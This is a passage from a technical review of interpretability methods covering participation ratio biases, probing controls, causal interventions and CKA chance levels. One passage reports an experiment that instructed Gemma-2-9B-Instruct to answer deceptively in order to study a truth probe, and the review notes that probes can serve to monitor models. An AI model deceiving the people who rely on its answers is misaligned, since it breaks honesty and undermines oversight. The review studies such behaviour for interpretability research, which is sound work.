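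The output layer can make up for such a difference by giving the smaller entry a larger weight. If the easy feature sets one entry to 3 or −3 and the hard feature sets another to 1 or −1, like animal and tense in layer A, a weight of 1 on the first entry and 3 on the second makes the two answers equally strong. The participation ratio is still only 1.22, although the network depends on both entries equally.

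Individual neurons showed the same imbalance. Most responded to the easy feature, and even neurons that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. Someone who labelled each neuron by whatever drives it most would hardly notice the hard feature.

The order of learning partly explains this gap. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Features that are more common in the training data also take up more variance.

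The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in more than one way. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is true. One network could compute it by adding a neuron for "a but not b" to a neuron for "b but not a". Another could subtract a neuron for "a and b" from a neuron for "a or b". Both get XOR right, but the first network's neurons give the same outputs for "both" and "neither", while the second network's give the same outputs for "only a" and "only b". No transformation can therefore turn one layer's activations into the other's, and the CKA between them is only 0.20.

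This makes comparisons between networks misleading. Using representational similarity analysis, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to one another. In another comparison, networks that had learned several hard features resembled one another less than they resembled networks that had learned only easy features and could not do the hard tasks.

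Variance still carries some information. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the easy feature does affect the output, and the network trained on both features resembles the easy-only networks because it does part of the same computation. Giving every direction equal weight would not help, because a network with two outputs of this kind can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, and nearly all the other directions have no effect on behaviour. We can't tell from its variance whether a low-variance direction is essential or pure noise.

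Interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers often choose what to intervene on by looking at the leading components. They can confirm that those components matter and still miss others that matter too. The network described here is tiny, but Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and cite similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

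Homomorphic encryption is an extreme example of how a system can compute with features that no simple analysis of its internal states would find. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted data without decrypting it. The method is too slow for many practical uses, which is one reason to doubt that trained networks do anything so opaque.

### Few dimensions and simple computations

If reducing a layer to a few dimensions doesn't change a network's behavior, those dimensions seem to contain the whole mechanism. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the behavior also stays the same on inputs unlike those used in training.

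Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. An attention head in the second layer does this by matching queries with keys. The researchers collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions along which these varied most, and projected all queries and keys onto the top few of those directions.

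The reduced model, which kept only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the reduced model often disagreed with it. A researcher who had studied only the reduced model would have wrongly predicted that the original would fail on them.

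The leading dimensions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that the model needs for unfamiliar strings. With eight dimensions, the reduced model reproduced many of the original's mistakes on deeply nested strings, but it also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The reduced models matched the originals less well on other programming languages than on Java, and the gap was largest on tasks that require precise matching, such as repeating a name from earlier in the code. One attention head appears to do this copying. Reducing it from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original model on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. Deeper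 nesting in Java produced no clear gap.

These models were small, and the experiments reduced one part at a time. Friedman and colleagues also note that the gap might shrink if the data used to find the leading directions included unfamiliar inputs. Variance is also an awkward guide to queries and keys, because multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it changes their variances but not what the head does. Still, the experiments show that four dimensions can be enough for the inputs someone tested but not for other inputs to the same model.

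### Too few inputs make the ratio too low

The participation ratio also depends on how many inputs a researcher uses. Suppose activations vary independently along d dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the true ratio is d. The researcher records n inputs, x₁ to x_n, and computes the ratio from the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. The eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of an activation vector, which is about d. Their squares add up to

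(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (x_i · x_j)²

In n of these n² terms, i and j are the same input. The dot product is then about d, so each of these terms is about d². In the remaining terms the inputs are different, and the squared dot product averages d. The sum is therefore about d²/n + d, which gives

PR ≈ d² / (d + d²/n) = dn / (d + n)

With 4,096 true dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the measured ratio is about 804.

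Chun and colleagues derived a more general rule, which holds approximately if the activation vectors have similar lengths and the numbers involved are large. When a researcher records every neuron in a layer, as is usual with artificial networks, it becomes

1/PR_measured ≈ 1/n + 1/PR_true

In brain recordings, which include only a sample of the neurons, the number of recorded neurons adds another term of the same kind.

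By this rule, the measured ratio is within 10% of the true one only if there are at least nine times as many inputs as true effective dimensions. Small samples also shrink the differences between layers. With 500 inputs, two layers with true ratios of 1,000 and 4,000 would have measured ratios of 333 and 444. Measuring one model with more inputs than another can make their ratios differ even when the true ratios are the same.

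The bias comes from the terms that pair an input with itself, so Chun and colleagues leave them out. If the true mean is known to be zero, their estimator for a layer with all its neurons recorded is

PR = Σ_{i≠j} ‖x_i‖² ‖x_j‖² / Σ_{i≠j} (x_i · x_j)²

For the data above, the terms in the numerator average d² and those in the denominator average d, so the estimate is about d regardless of n. Usually the mean is unknown, and estimating it from the same inputs brings back some of the bias. The full version corrects for this too. Writing ⟨…⟩ for an average over distinct inputs i, j, l and r, it divides

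⟨‖x_i‖² ‖x_j‖²⟩ − 2⟨‖x_i‖² (x_j · x_l)⟩ + ⟨(x_i · x_j)(x_l · x_r)⟩

by

⟨(x_i · x_j)²⟩ − 2⟨(x_i · x_j)(x_j · x_l)⟩ + ⟨(x_i · x_j)(x_l · x_r)⟩

It needs at least four inputs. A small bias remains, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased result.

On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions and added noise, the estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 recorded neurons, the uncorrected ratio would be only about 29 under the general rule. Nobody knows the true dimensionality of real activations, so Chun and colleagues could test only whether the estimate for them stayed the same as the sample grew. The estimator was the most stable of those they compared on four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans.

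They also applied the corrected estimate to a Llama 3 model with 4,096 neurons per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was much too low, but it still correctly showed dimensionality rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers. Uncorrected ratios can therefore be good enough to compare layers roughly on the same inputs, but not to establish how many dimensions a layer has.

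### Collapsed models that look interpretable

A low ratio can be a sign that training has gone wrong. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. Three runs went badly, and the table compares them with the other five. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The legibility score measures how well a neuron's weights predict which eight tokens activate it most.

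| Measurement | Five good runs | Three failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0 to 19.7 | 21.6 to 39.5 |
| Participation ratio, first five layers | 98 to 107 | 30 to 46 |
| Legibility score | 34% to 38% | 41% to 49% |

Every failed model scored as more legible than every good one. Oskin attributes this to collapsed representations having less variety, which makes them easier to predict. One layer had only 2.2 effective dimensions out of 768 in one failed model, and only 1.1 in another.

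Another score measured how strongly each neuron's response was concentrated on a single name. A nearly one-dimensional model scored 16.9 times the value expected by chance, but the responses of its 1,536 neurons were concentrated on only nine different names. Oskin therefore reports a model's quality beside every legibility score.

In this case the participation ratio correctly identified the bad models, and the legibility score was misleading. Oskin also checked whether noise had distorted the ratio. He had computed it from each token's average activations over a sample of contexts, and the error in those averages adds variance in every direction, which raises the ratio. If 40 of 768 directions have a true variance of 1 and noise adds 0.05 to all 768, the ratio rises from 40 to about 134.

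To remove this effect, he split the contexts into two halves, computed the averages separately for each, and used the covariance between the halves. Noise that is independent in the two halves cancels on average. The ratio changed by less than 1 in every run, so noise does not explain the gap between good and failed models.

### Whether isotropy helps

Activations are isotropic if they vary equally in every direction, in which case the participation ratio equals the number of neurons. Many researchers have treated the opposite, anisotropy, as a defect. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Mu and Viswanath improved word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, by subtracting their mean and removing a few leading components, which mostly encoded word frequency. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) cites studies that link anisotropy and low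 effective rank (another measure of dimensionality) to a decline in small Pythia models' performance.

In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) argue that much of the earlier evidence of anisotropy rests on a poor measure. Many studies treated a high average cosine between random activations as a sign of anisotropy, but a shared offset can raise the average cosine without affecting the covariance. Penalizing the average cosine during training mainly shifted the mean. The resulting models still scored only 0.004 to 0.007 on Rudman and Eickhoff's own measure of isotropy, which runs from 0 to 1.

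Their measure, IsoScore*, uses a covariance matrix stabilised with data from a larger sample. With d neurons, its formula simplifies to

(PR − 1) / (d − 1)

In a layer with 768 neurons, the scores of 0.004 to 0.007 therefore correspond to only about 4 to 6 effective dimensions.

Rudman and Eickhoff then changed isotropy directly. They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks, adding a term to the training objective that could raise or lower the score. Lowering isotropy beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, with one tie and five losses. The median gain was only about 0.3 points, and the largest gain and largest loss were both about 1.2 points. They tuned more settings for their own method than for ordinary fine-tuning, which could account for part of these small gains.

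Rudman and Eickhoff provide better evidence by varying the strength of the term. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on three tasks and weakly for ALBERT on two others. They acknowledge that results from fine-tuning may not carry over to training from scratch.

One reason lower isotropy might help is that classification depends on clusters, and clusters are anisotropic. Suppose activations in a 768-dimensional layer have variance 1 in every direction. Centering two equally large classes at +5 and −5 along one axis makes them easy to tell apart but lowers the participation ratio from 768 to about 436.

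Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, compared 18 language models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and OPT families. They measured anisotropy as the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, and compression as

−½ (log λ₁ + … + log λ_d)

Compression measured in this way rose with anisotropy. Its rank correlation with model size was 0.94, but its correlation with average benchmark scores was only 0.45. The logarithm explains much of this mismatch. An eigenvalue of 0.000001 adds 6.9 to the compression score, while an eigenvalue of 10 subtracts 1.2, so a model can appear highly compressed because it has many directions that contain almost nothing but noise. Zang and colleagues call this "compression hacking". Versions of the score that limit the influence of tiny eigenvalues correlated with benchmark scores at 0.92 to 0.97.

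The paper claims that anisotropy harms performance, but its results table gives a correlation of 0.70 between anisotropy and average benchmark score. If the printed sign is correct, more anisotropic models tended to score higher. The paper's measure is also fragile, because a small constant is added to every eigenvalue, and when a text has fewer tokens than the layer has neurons, the smallest eigenvalue is just that constant.

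Capable models also differ widely in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that, of six large models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the most anisotropic embeddings, about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next highest model.

The results on isotropy and on collapsed models are compatible if performance depends on which distinctions a representation loses. A model that has to predict arbitrary text needs many distinctions, and Oskin's failed models had probably lost some of them. But a model fine-tuned to sort sentences into two classes can discard most distinctions without harm. A high or low participation ratio is therefore evidence of quality only if one also knows the task and the model's performance on it.

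### What to report beside the number

Researchers who report effective dimensionality should give the number of inputs and repeat the calculation with half and a quarter of them. If the ratio keeps rising with the sample size, they should use the corrected estimator. They should also say which inputs and token positions they used, because a few extreme tokens can supply most of the variance.

Researchers should state whether they centred the activations, because centring can greatly change the participation ratio. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, where one dimension has a mean of 30, the ratio is 768 with centring and about 3.4 without it.

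The full spectrum of eigenvalues is worth plotting because very different layers can have the same participation ratio. Ten equal nonzero eigenvalues give a ratio of 10. One eigenvalue of 461 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1 also give a ratio of about 10, although the thousand small directions together hold 68% of the variance.

A final check is to **ablate the low-variance directions** by setting the components along them to their averages, then measure performance on every task the claim covers, including on inputs unlike those used to compute the directions. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and asking which parts of it the known features explain. In their two-question network, keeping only the leading components would leave the easy answers intact but make the hard ones fail, which would show that those components omit something important.

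## Probing accuracy

A probe will use anything in the activations that predicts its label, even if it isn't the property the researcher had in mind or the network never uses it. Researchers can rule out many other explanations for a probe's accuracy by defining the label, splitting the data, choosing the probe's capacity, running controls and then intervening on the network, in that order.

### Defining the label

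To find out when a language model settles on an answer, researchers might train a probe to predict the final answer from activations recorded partway through the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. High accuracy could mean that the model has already settled on an answer, or that it is about to write that answer's name, since the activations must then carry the information needed to write it.

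In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) chose positions where the two explanations lead to different predictions. They gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. They kept only cases in which the model had not yet named the right candidate and later answered correctly. They then trained two probes of the same kind on these activations.

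The probe for the next candidate the model would name was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Guessing is more accurate for the next candidate because that candidate is always a wrong answer, which leaves fewer options. Accuracy for the final answer rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion to 85.7% one token before.

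The order reversed in another setting. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while a probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23 points. The model, task, positions and probe all differed between the two experiments, so Han and colleagues can't tell what caused the reversal. Anyone who uses an answer probe should train a second one for the most plausible competing label, at the same positions.

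### Splitting the data

Splitting inputs randomly into training and test sets often makes the test too easy. Suppose 100 documents contribute 20 sentences each, and all the sentences in a document have the same label. After a random split, nearly every test sentence has other sentences from the same document in the training set. A probe that only recognises documents would score close to 100% on this test but would perform at chance on new documents.

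The remedy is to hold out whole groups of examples from training. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested emotion probes only on speakers excluded from the probes' training data. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) kept words associated with a label, such as particular verbs for tense, from appearing in both training and test sentences.

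Choosing a layer by its test accuracy also inflates the reported accuracy. With 100 test inputs and no real signal, accuracy on a yes-or-no label varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest accuracy among 32 independent layers would average about 60%. Real layers resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller, but researchers should still choose the layer and the probe's settings on data separate from the test set.

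In *Excess Separability*, Florian Braun (2026) recommends rerunning the whole analysis with random labels. If the probe still beats its baseline on new inputs, information is leaking from the test set, usually because of how the researcher standardised or split the data.

### Choosing the probe's capacity

A probe's capacity is the complexity of the rules it can learn, and a probe with a hidden layer of its own has much more capacity than a linear one. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) pointed out that such a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing structure in the activations.

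The control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If "cat" is assigned the label "verb", every occurrence of "cat" is labelled a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, with 45 part-of-speech labels:

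| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with this layer was slightly more accurate with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights and, for parts of speech, using fewer training sentences all improved it.

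Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have the advantage in accuracy because it makes words easier to identify.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and the activations R:

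I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. No probe's expected loss can be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activations hold about the label. If past and present tense are equally common, H(T) is 1 bit. A linear probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits on new inputs indicates that the activations hold at least 0.6 bits about tense. If a larger probe lowers the loss to 0.1 bits, the activations hold at least 0.9 bits. By this reasoning, researchers should always use the best probe they can train.

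The same theory implies that activations cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations hold exactly as much information as the sentence, and this would usually be true of an untrained network too. Training can change how easily a probe extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction needs a formal definition. This is a good reason to limit a probe's capacity after all, particularly to weighted sums, since the next layer also begins by computing weighted sums of the activations.

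In place of control tasks, they propose control functions. A control function c discards part of the activations' content, for example by keeping only the identity of the word. The gain is then

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

BERT's activations gave higher estimates than word identity alone for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. They gave higher estimates for grammatical dependency labels in every language, but by at most 12%. High accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about BERT's use of context, because most words have the same part of speech wherever they occur. Belinkov reports that later work found control functions and control tasks almost equivalent as criteria, in theory and in practice.

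Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in one number, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that memorises random labels can be accurate, but it takes many bits to describe, so it scores badly. The paper also reports that, unlike selectivity, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe's settings.

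Control tasks assume that activations cannot encode a random task, which can be false. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses prompting to get labels from the language model itself. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, the gap between these two scores, it was the worst probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption about random tasks. Activations that identify a word help a probe look up its random label, so selectivity partly measures how hard it is to identify words from a layer.

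A simpler check is to increase the probe's capacity and compare its accuracy on training inputs with its accuracy on new ones. Han and colleagues trained four probes to predict the final answer from activations recorded before the model had written any reasoning. From the smallest probe to the largest, training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9%. Accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected from guessing, so the larger probes had only memorised more of the training data.

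### Controlling for position and surface differences

Control tasks suit properties of individual words. For other properties, researchers need a control for whatever else could predict the label, commonly position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation vector from a chain of thought will lead to success on a task. Vectors from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls at all 50 combinations of task and layer tested, and their AUROC was higher by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

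Jiang's control swapped labels between whole sequences, so each label kept its position. On a nested-bracket task where position alone allows 24.2% accuracy, the control probes scored about that and the real probes scored 100%. Such a control can also expose a flawed experiment. Han and colleagues did not count one reasoning model as evidence because, when they shuffled the labels for the next option, the probe still scored 42.6% instead of the expected 33%. This happened because models tend to discuss options in order.

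When the positive and negative inputs come from different sources, they may differ in topic, length or style. Tests for benchmark contamination have this problem. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions were in a model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Researchers have tried to detect contamination by training a probe to separate texts the model has seen from texts it hasn't. A probe by Liu et al. reached an AUROC of 0.698 on the WikiMIA dataset, in which the seen texts are older than the unseen ones.

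Florian Braun built a classifier from character sequences, text length, punctuation, averaged token embeddings and a different model's word probabilities, using nothing computed by the model's layers. It separated the two halves of WikiMIA with 86% accuracy, so a probe's success there is not evidence that the model remembers anything. The same kind of classifier scored 49% to 52% on training and held-out texts from the Pile, a large training corpus that was split more evenly. Liu et al.'s probe fell to 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on some of a benchmark's questions but not others.

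Correcting a probe's accuracy by subtracting the surface classifier's can make the result more misleading. In simulations without contamination, a test based on the largest difference across layers gave false alarms in 3% of runs when the surface classifier had 96 inputs and in 99% when it had 1,200. The extra inputs lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison.

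Florian Braun's method instead examines how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer and compares that curve with one for two groups of unseen texts. It found no contamination in the well-matched sets. On a model trained on seven copies of some benchmark questions, one result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in the comparison curve. A model trained on 50 copies gave no significant result. The method records activations before the answer appears in the text, because after that point a probe could detect how well the model had predicted the answer, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain.

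### Decodable but not used

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, since accuracy was only 61% to 63% when the initial vectors were random.

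They then replaced natural language with pairs of strings made from the letters a, b and c. The networks had to decide whether both strings in a pair began with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted a c after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so its presence was noise. A probe still detected the c at well above chance. The probe did worse when the network had fewer hidden neurons, although the network's accuracy on its own task barely changed. Networks with spare capacity may therefore keep information that the task does not require.

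Elazar and colleagues tested use directly in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on and trained a new probe on what was left, repeating this to strip out as much of the property as possible. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four observations that together would show that a model uses a property:

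1. A probe can decode the property.
2. Removing it makes word prediction worse.
3. Removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
4. Adding the property back restores most of the performance.

The 2025 paper repeated Elazar and colleagues' procedure. Its numbers differed slightly, but it again found that high probe accuracy did not show that the model used a property to predict words. Repeated removal can delete unrelated information along with the property, so the paper also tried methods meant to remove the property more precisely.

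In recent speech models, a probe can be much more accurate than the model's own answers. Peng and Nuchged asked five models whether speakers sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, using two collections of recordings. The models were right 47% of the time on average. A linear probe on the activations from which each model produces its answer was right 75% of the time.

Some of the gap between the models' accuracy and the probes' accuracy could be recovered from the scores that the models gave to the four options. Correcting these scores for each model's general preference for some options, without labels, raised accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten model-dataset combinations. The rest was not in those scores. On one dataset, Phi-4-MM answered 28% of questions correctly, the best linear rule applied to its option scores reached 35%, and the probe on its full activations reached 72%.

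To see whether the models used this additional information, Peng and Nuchged took pairs of clips in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They copied one clip's activations along four directions into the other's, and compared the effect with copying along four random directions. Copying the four directions that the output layer uses to score the options changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than copying random directions did. Copying four other directions, chosen because a probe could decode emotion from them, changed it at most 2 points more often. A model could still use emotion that is spread over more than four directions, or use it at an earlier layer. In the one case they tested across layers, the directions chosen with the probe had their largest effect partway through the model.

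A direction can affect behaviour even when most of the features it points towards do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a truth probe whose direction was already known to influence a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 features. They made two rankings of these features, one by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and the other by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one.

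Some features ranked high both by their match with the probe and by their effect on the answer. Ablating 16 of these flipped the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it for 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only by their match with the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Some of this difference was expected, because the second ranking selects features that affect the answer. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12.2% for features high on both rankings against 8.5% for those high only on the probe ranking.

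How closely a feature matches the probe's weights is a poor guide to its effect, partly because the match ignores how active the feature is. A feature with a match of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's reading, while one with a match of 0.3 and an activation of 5 adds 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account in choosing 16 features, those features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best matches.

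Han and colleagues also tested whether the decoded candidates affect what the model writes. They pushed the activations in the direction that most increased the probe's score for a chosen candidate. To check the method, they applied the same push where the model writes its final answer, since a working intervention should change the answer there. The push changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion either way.

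In an exploratory follow-up, the researchers replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model then named the second candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. That result is nearly inevitable, because the vector just before a name must carry the information needed to write it. The model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This suggests that the next name can change without changing the final answer, but the researchers had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

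### Used but hard to decode

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both mismatches in a small vision transformer that had learned to count between one and ten black shapes in an image with perfect accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each one a token. It also has a separate CLS token, which gathers information from the patches for the final answer.

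The researchers trained linear probes to decode the count from single tokens. They also took an image with two objects, removed one object to make a second image, and patched activations between the model's runs on the two images.

| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Object, final | Above 90% | None |
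| CLS, middle | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final | High | Changes it |

One object appears in both images, and its patch looks the same in each. Copying its token's middle-layer activations from the two-object run into the one-object run nevertheless changed the answer from 1 to 2. These tokens therefore carry information about the rest of the image that the model uses, even though a probe could not accurately decode the count from them. With three or four objects, patching moved the answer towards the right number but often fell short of it, so the information was not a precise count.

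The two cases of high probing accuracy without an effect on the answer have different explanations. If the answer comes from the CLS token alone, object tokens after the last layer cannot affect it. The CLS token in the middle layers can still affect the answer, but later layers keep adding information to it from the patches of the original image, which could override the patched value. Patching therefore shows only that changing this one token was not enough to change the answer, and the model may still use the token.

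Sometimes a linear probe fails because the researcher chose the wrong label. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and it learned to predict legal moves from these lists alone. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong about a fifth of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were nearly always right. When the researchers used the nonlinear probes to alter the board state in the model's activations, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using information about the board that the linear probes had partly missed.

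Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that linear probes worked almost perfectly once they relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A piece is black when m × t = 1. A weighted sum of m and t gets at most three of the four combinations right, whereas a probe with a hidden layer can get all four right. Changing a piece from "mine" to "yours" along the linear directions also changed the predicted moves to match.

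### Used, but too little

Some information falls between the two extremes. Prosody is the rhythm and melody of speech, which can turn a statement into a question without changing a word. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested how well four audio models recognised questions and emotions in three conditions: with only a transcript, with the audio, and with a transcript plus a note describing the prosody. They calculated how far the audio closed the gap between the other two:

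(audio − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

If a model recognises 40% of questions from the transcript, 55% from the audio and 90% with the note, the audio provides 15 of the 50 percentage points gained with the note, so the model scores 30%. For telling questions from statements, three of the models scored between 30% and 36%. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, scored 0% because it answered "statement" for every clip unless the note identified the clip as a question, yet a linear probe perfectly separated questions from statements in its activations. In seven of eleven combinations of model and task, prosody was similarly decodable but underused. The note may set too high a standard, though, since a model that generally gives text more weight than sound would show the same pattern.

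Adding the average difference between two classes, such as angry minus neutral, to the activations shifted the answer scores in the expected direction in all 18 comparisons. Activations from a real clip of the opposite class had the same kind of effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips recognised as angry rose from 37% to 100%.

A strong enough push also made the models answer "angry" for some neutral clips, so it did not selectively correct their errors. Suppose a model answers "angry" when a score is above 0, and that two angry clips score −1 and 1 while two neutral clips score −3 and −0.5. If we add 2 to every score, the model recognises both angry clips instead of one but gets a neutral clip wrong, so accuracy stays at 75%. The experiments show that the answers depend on these activations, but they don't show that a simple push would make the models better at recognising prosody.

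### What high and low accuracy support

High accuracy supports a claim that the property is present, as long as the claim states its conditions. For example: "At layer 20 and the last prompt token, a linear probe recovers the speaker's emotion for speakers it was not trained on, more accurately than loudness, pitch and position allow." Such a claim is enough for someone who wants to reuse the activations for another task or monitor a model with a probe, because they need the property to be decodable on the relevant inputs, whether or not the model uses it. A claim about how the model produces its answers also requires an intervention.

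Low accuracy means only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, did not detect this label. It is stronger evidence that the signal is absent if the probe can detect a planted signal of known size. Han and colleagues ran this check on multiple-choice questions, using activations recorded before the model had written anything. The probe recovered the planted answer every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength. Without a planted signal, it identified the model's eventual answer only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. These results make a signal of the planted kind unlikely at the layer and position tested, but the model could encode its answer in some other form.

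The probe must also have learned something from its training data. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, some probes finished training with a higher loss than they started with. The researchers reported no accuracy for that experiment, because a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

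## Baselines for similarity scores

A similarity score needs a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with guessing. CKA's baseline can be high enough that two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons each score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs.

### Chance levels

Let K and L be the two n by n tables of dot products that CKA compares. Suppose that activations in both layers vary independently along d dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the two layers are unrelated. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, which is about d in both tables, so the n diagonal entries add about nd² to the numerator Σ K_ij L_ij. The off-diagonal entries of K and L agree in sign only half the time, and their products roughly cancel.

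The denominator contains the sum of the squared entries of each table. As in the calculation for the participation ratio, this is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the rest, which gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

For 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is 4,096/5,096, or 0.80. The layers seem similar only because, in both, each input resembles itself more than it resembles the others. With 100,000 inputs, the chance level would be 0.04.

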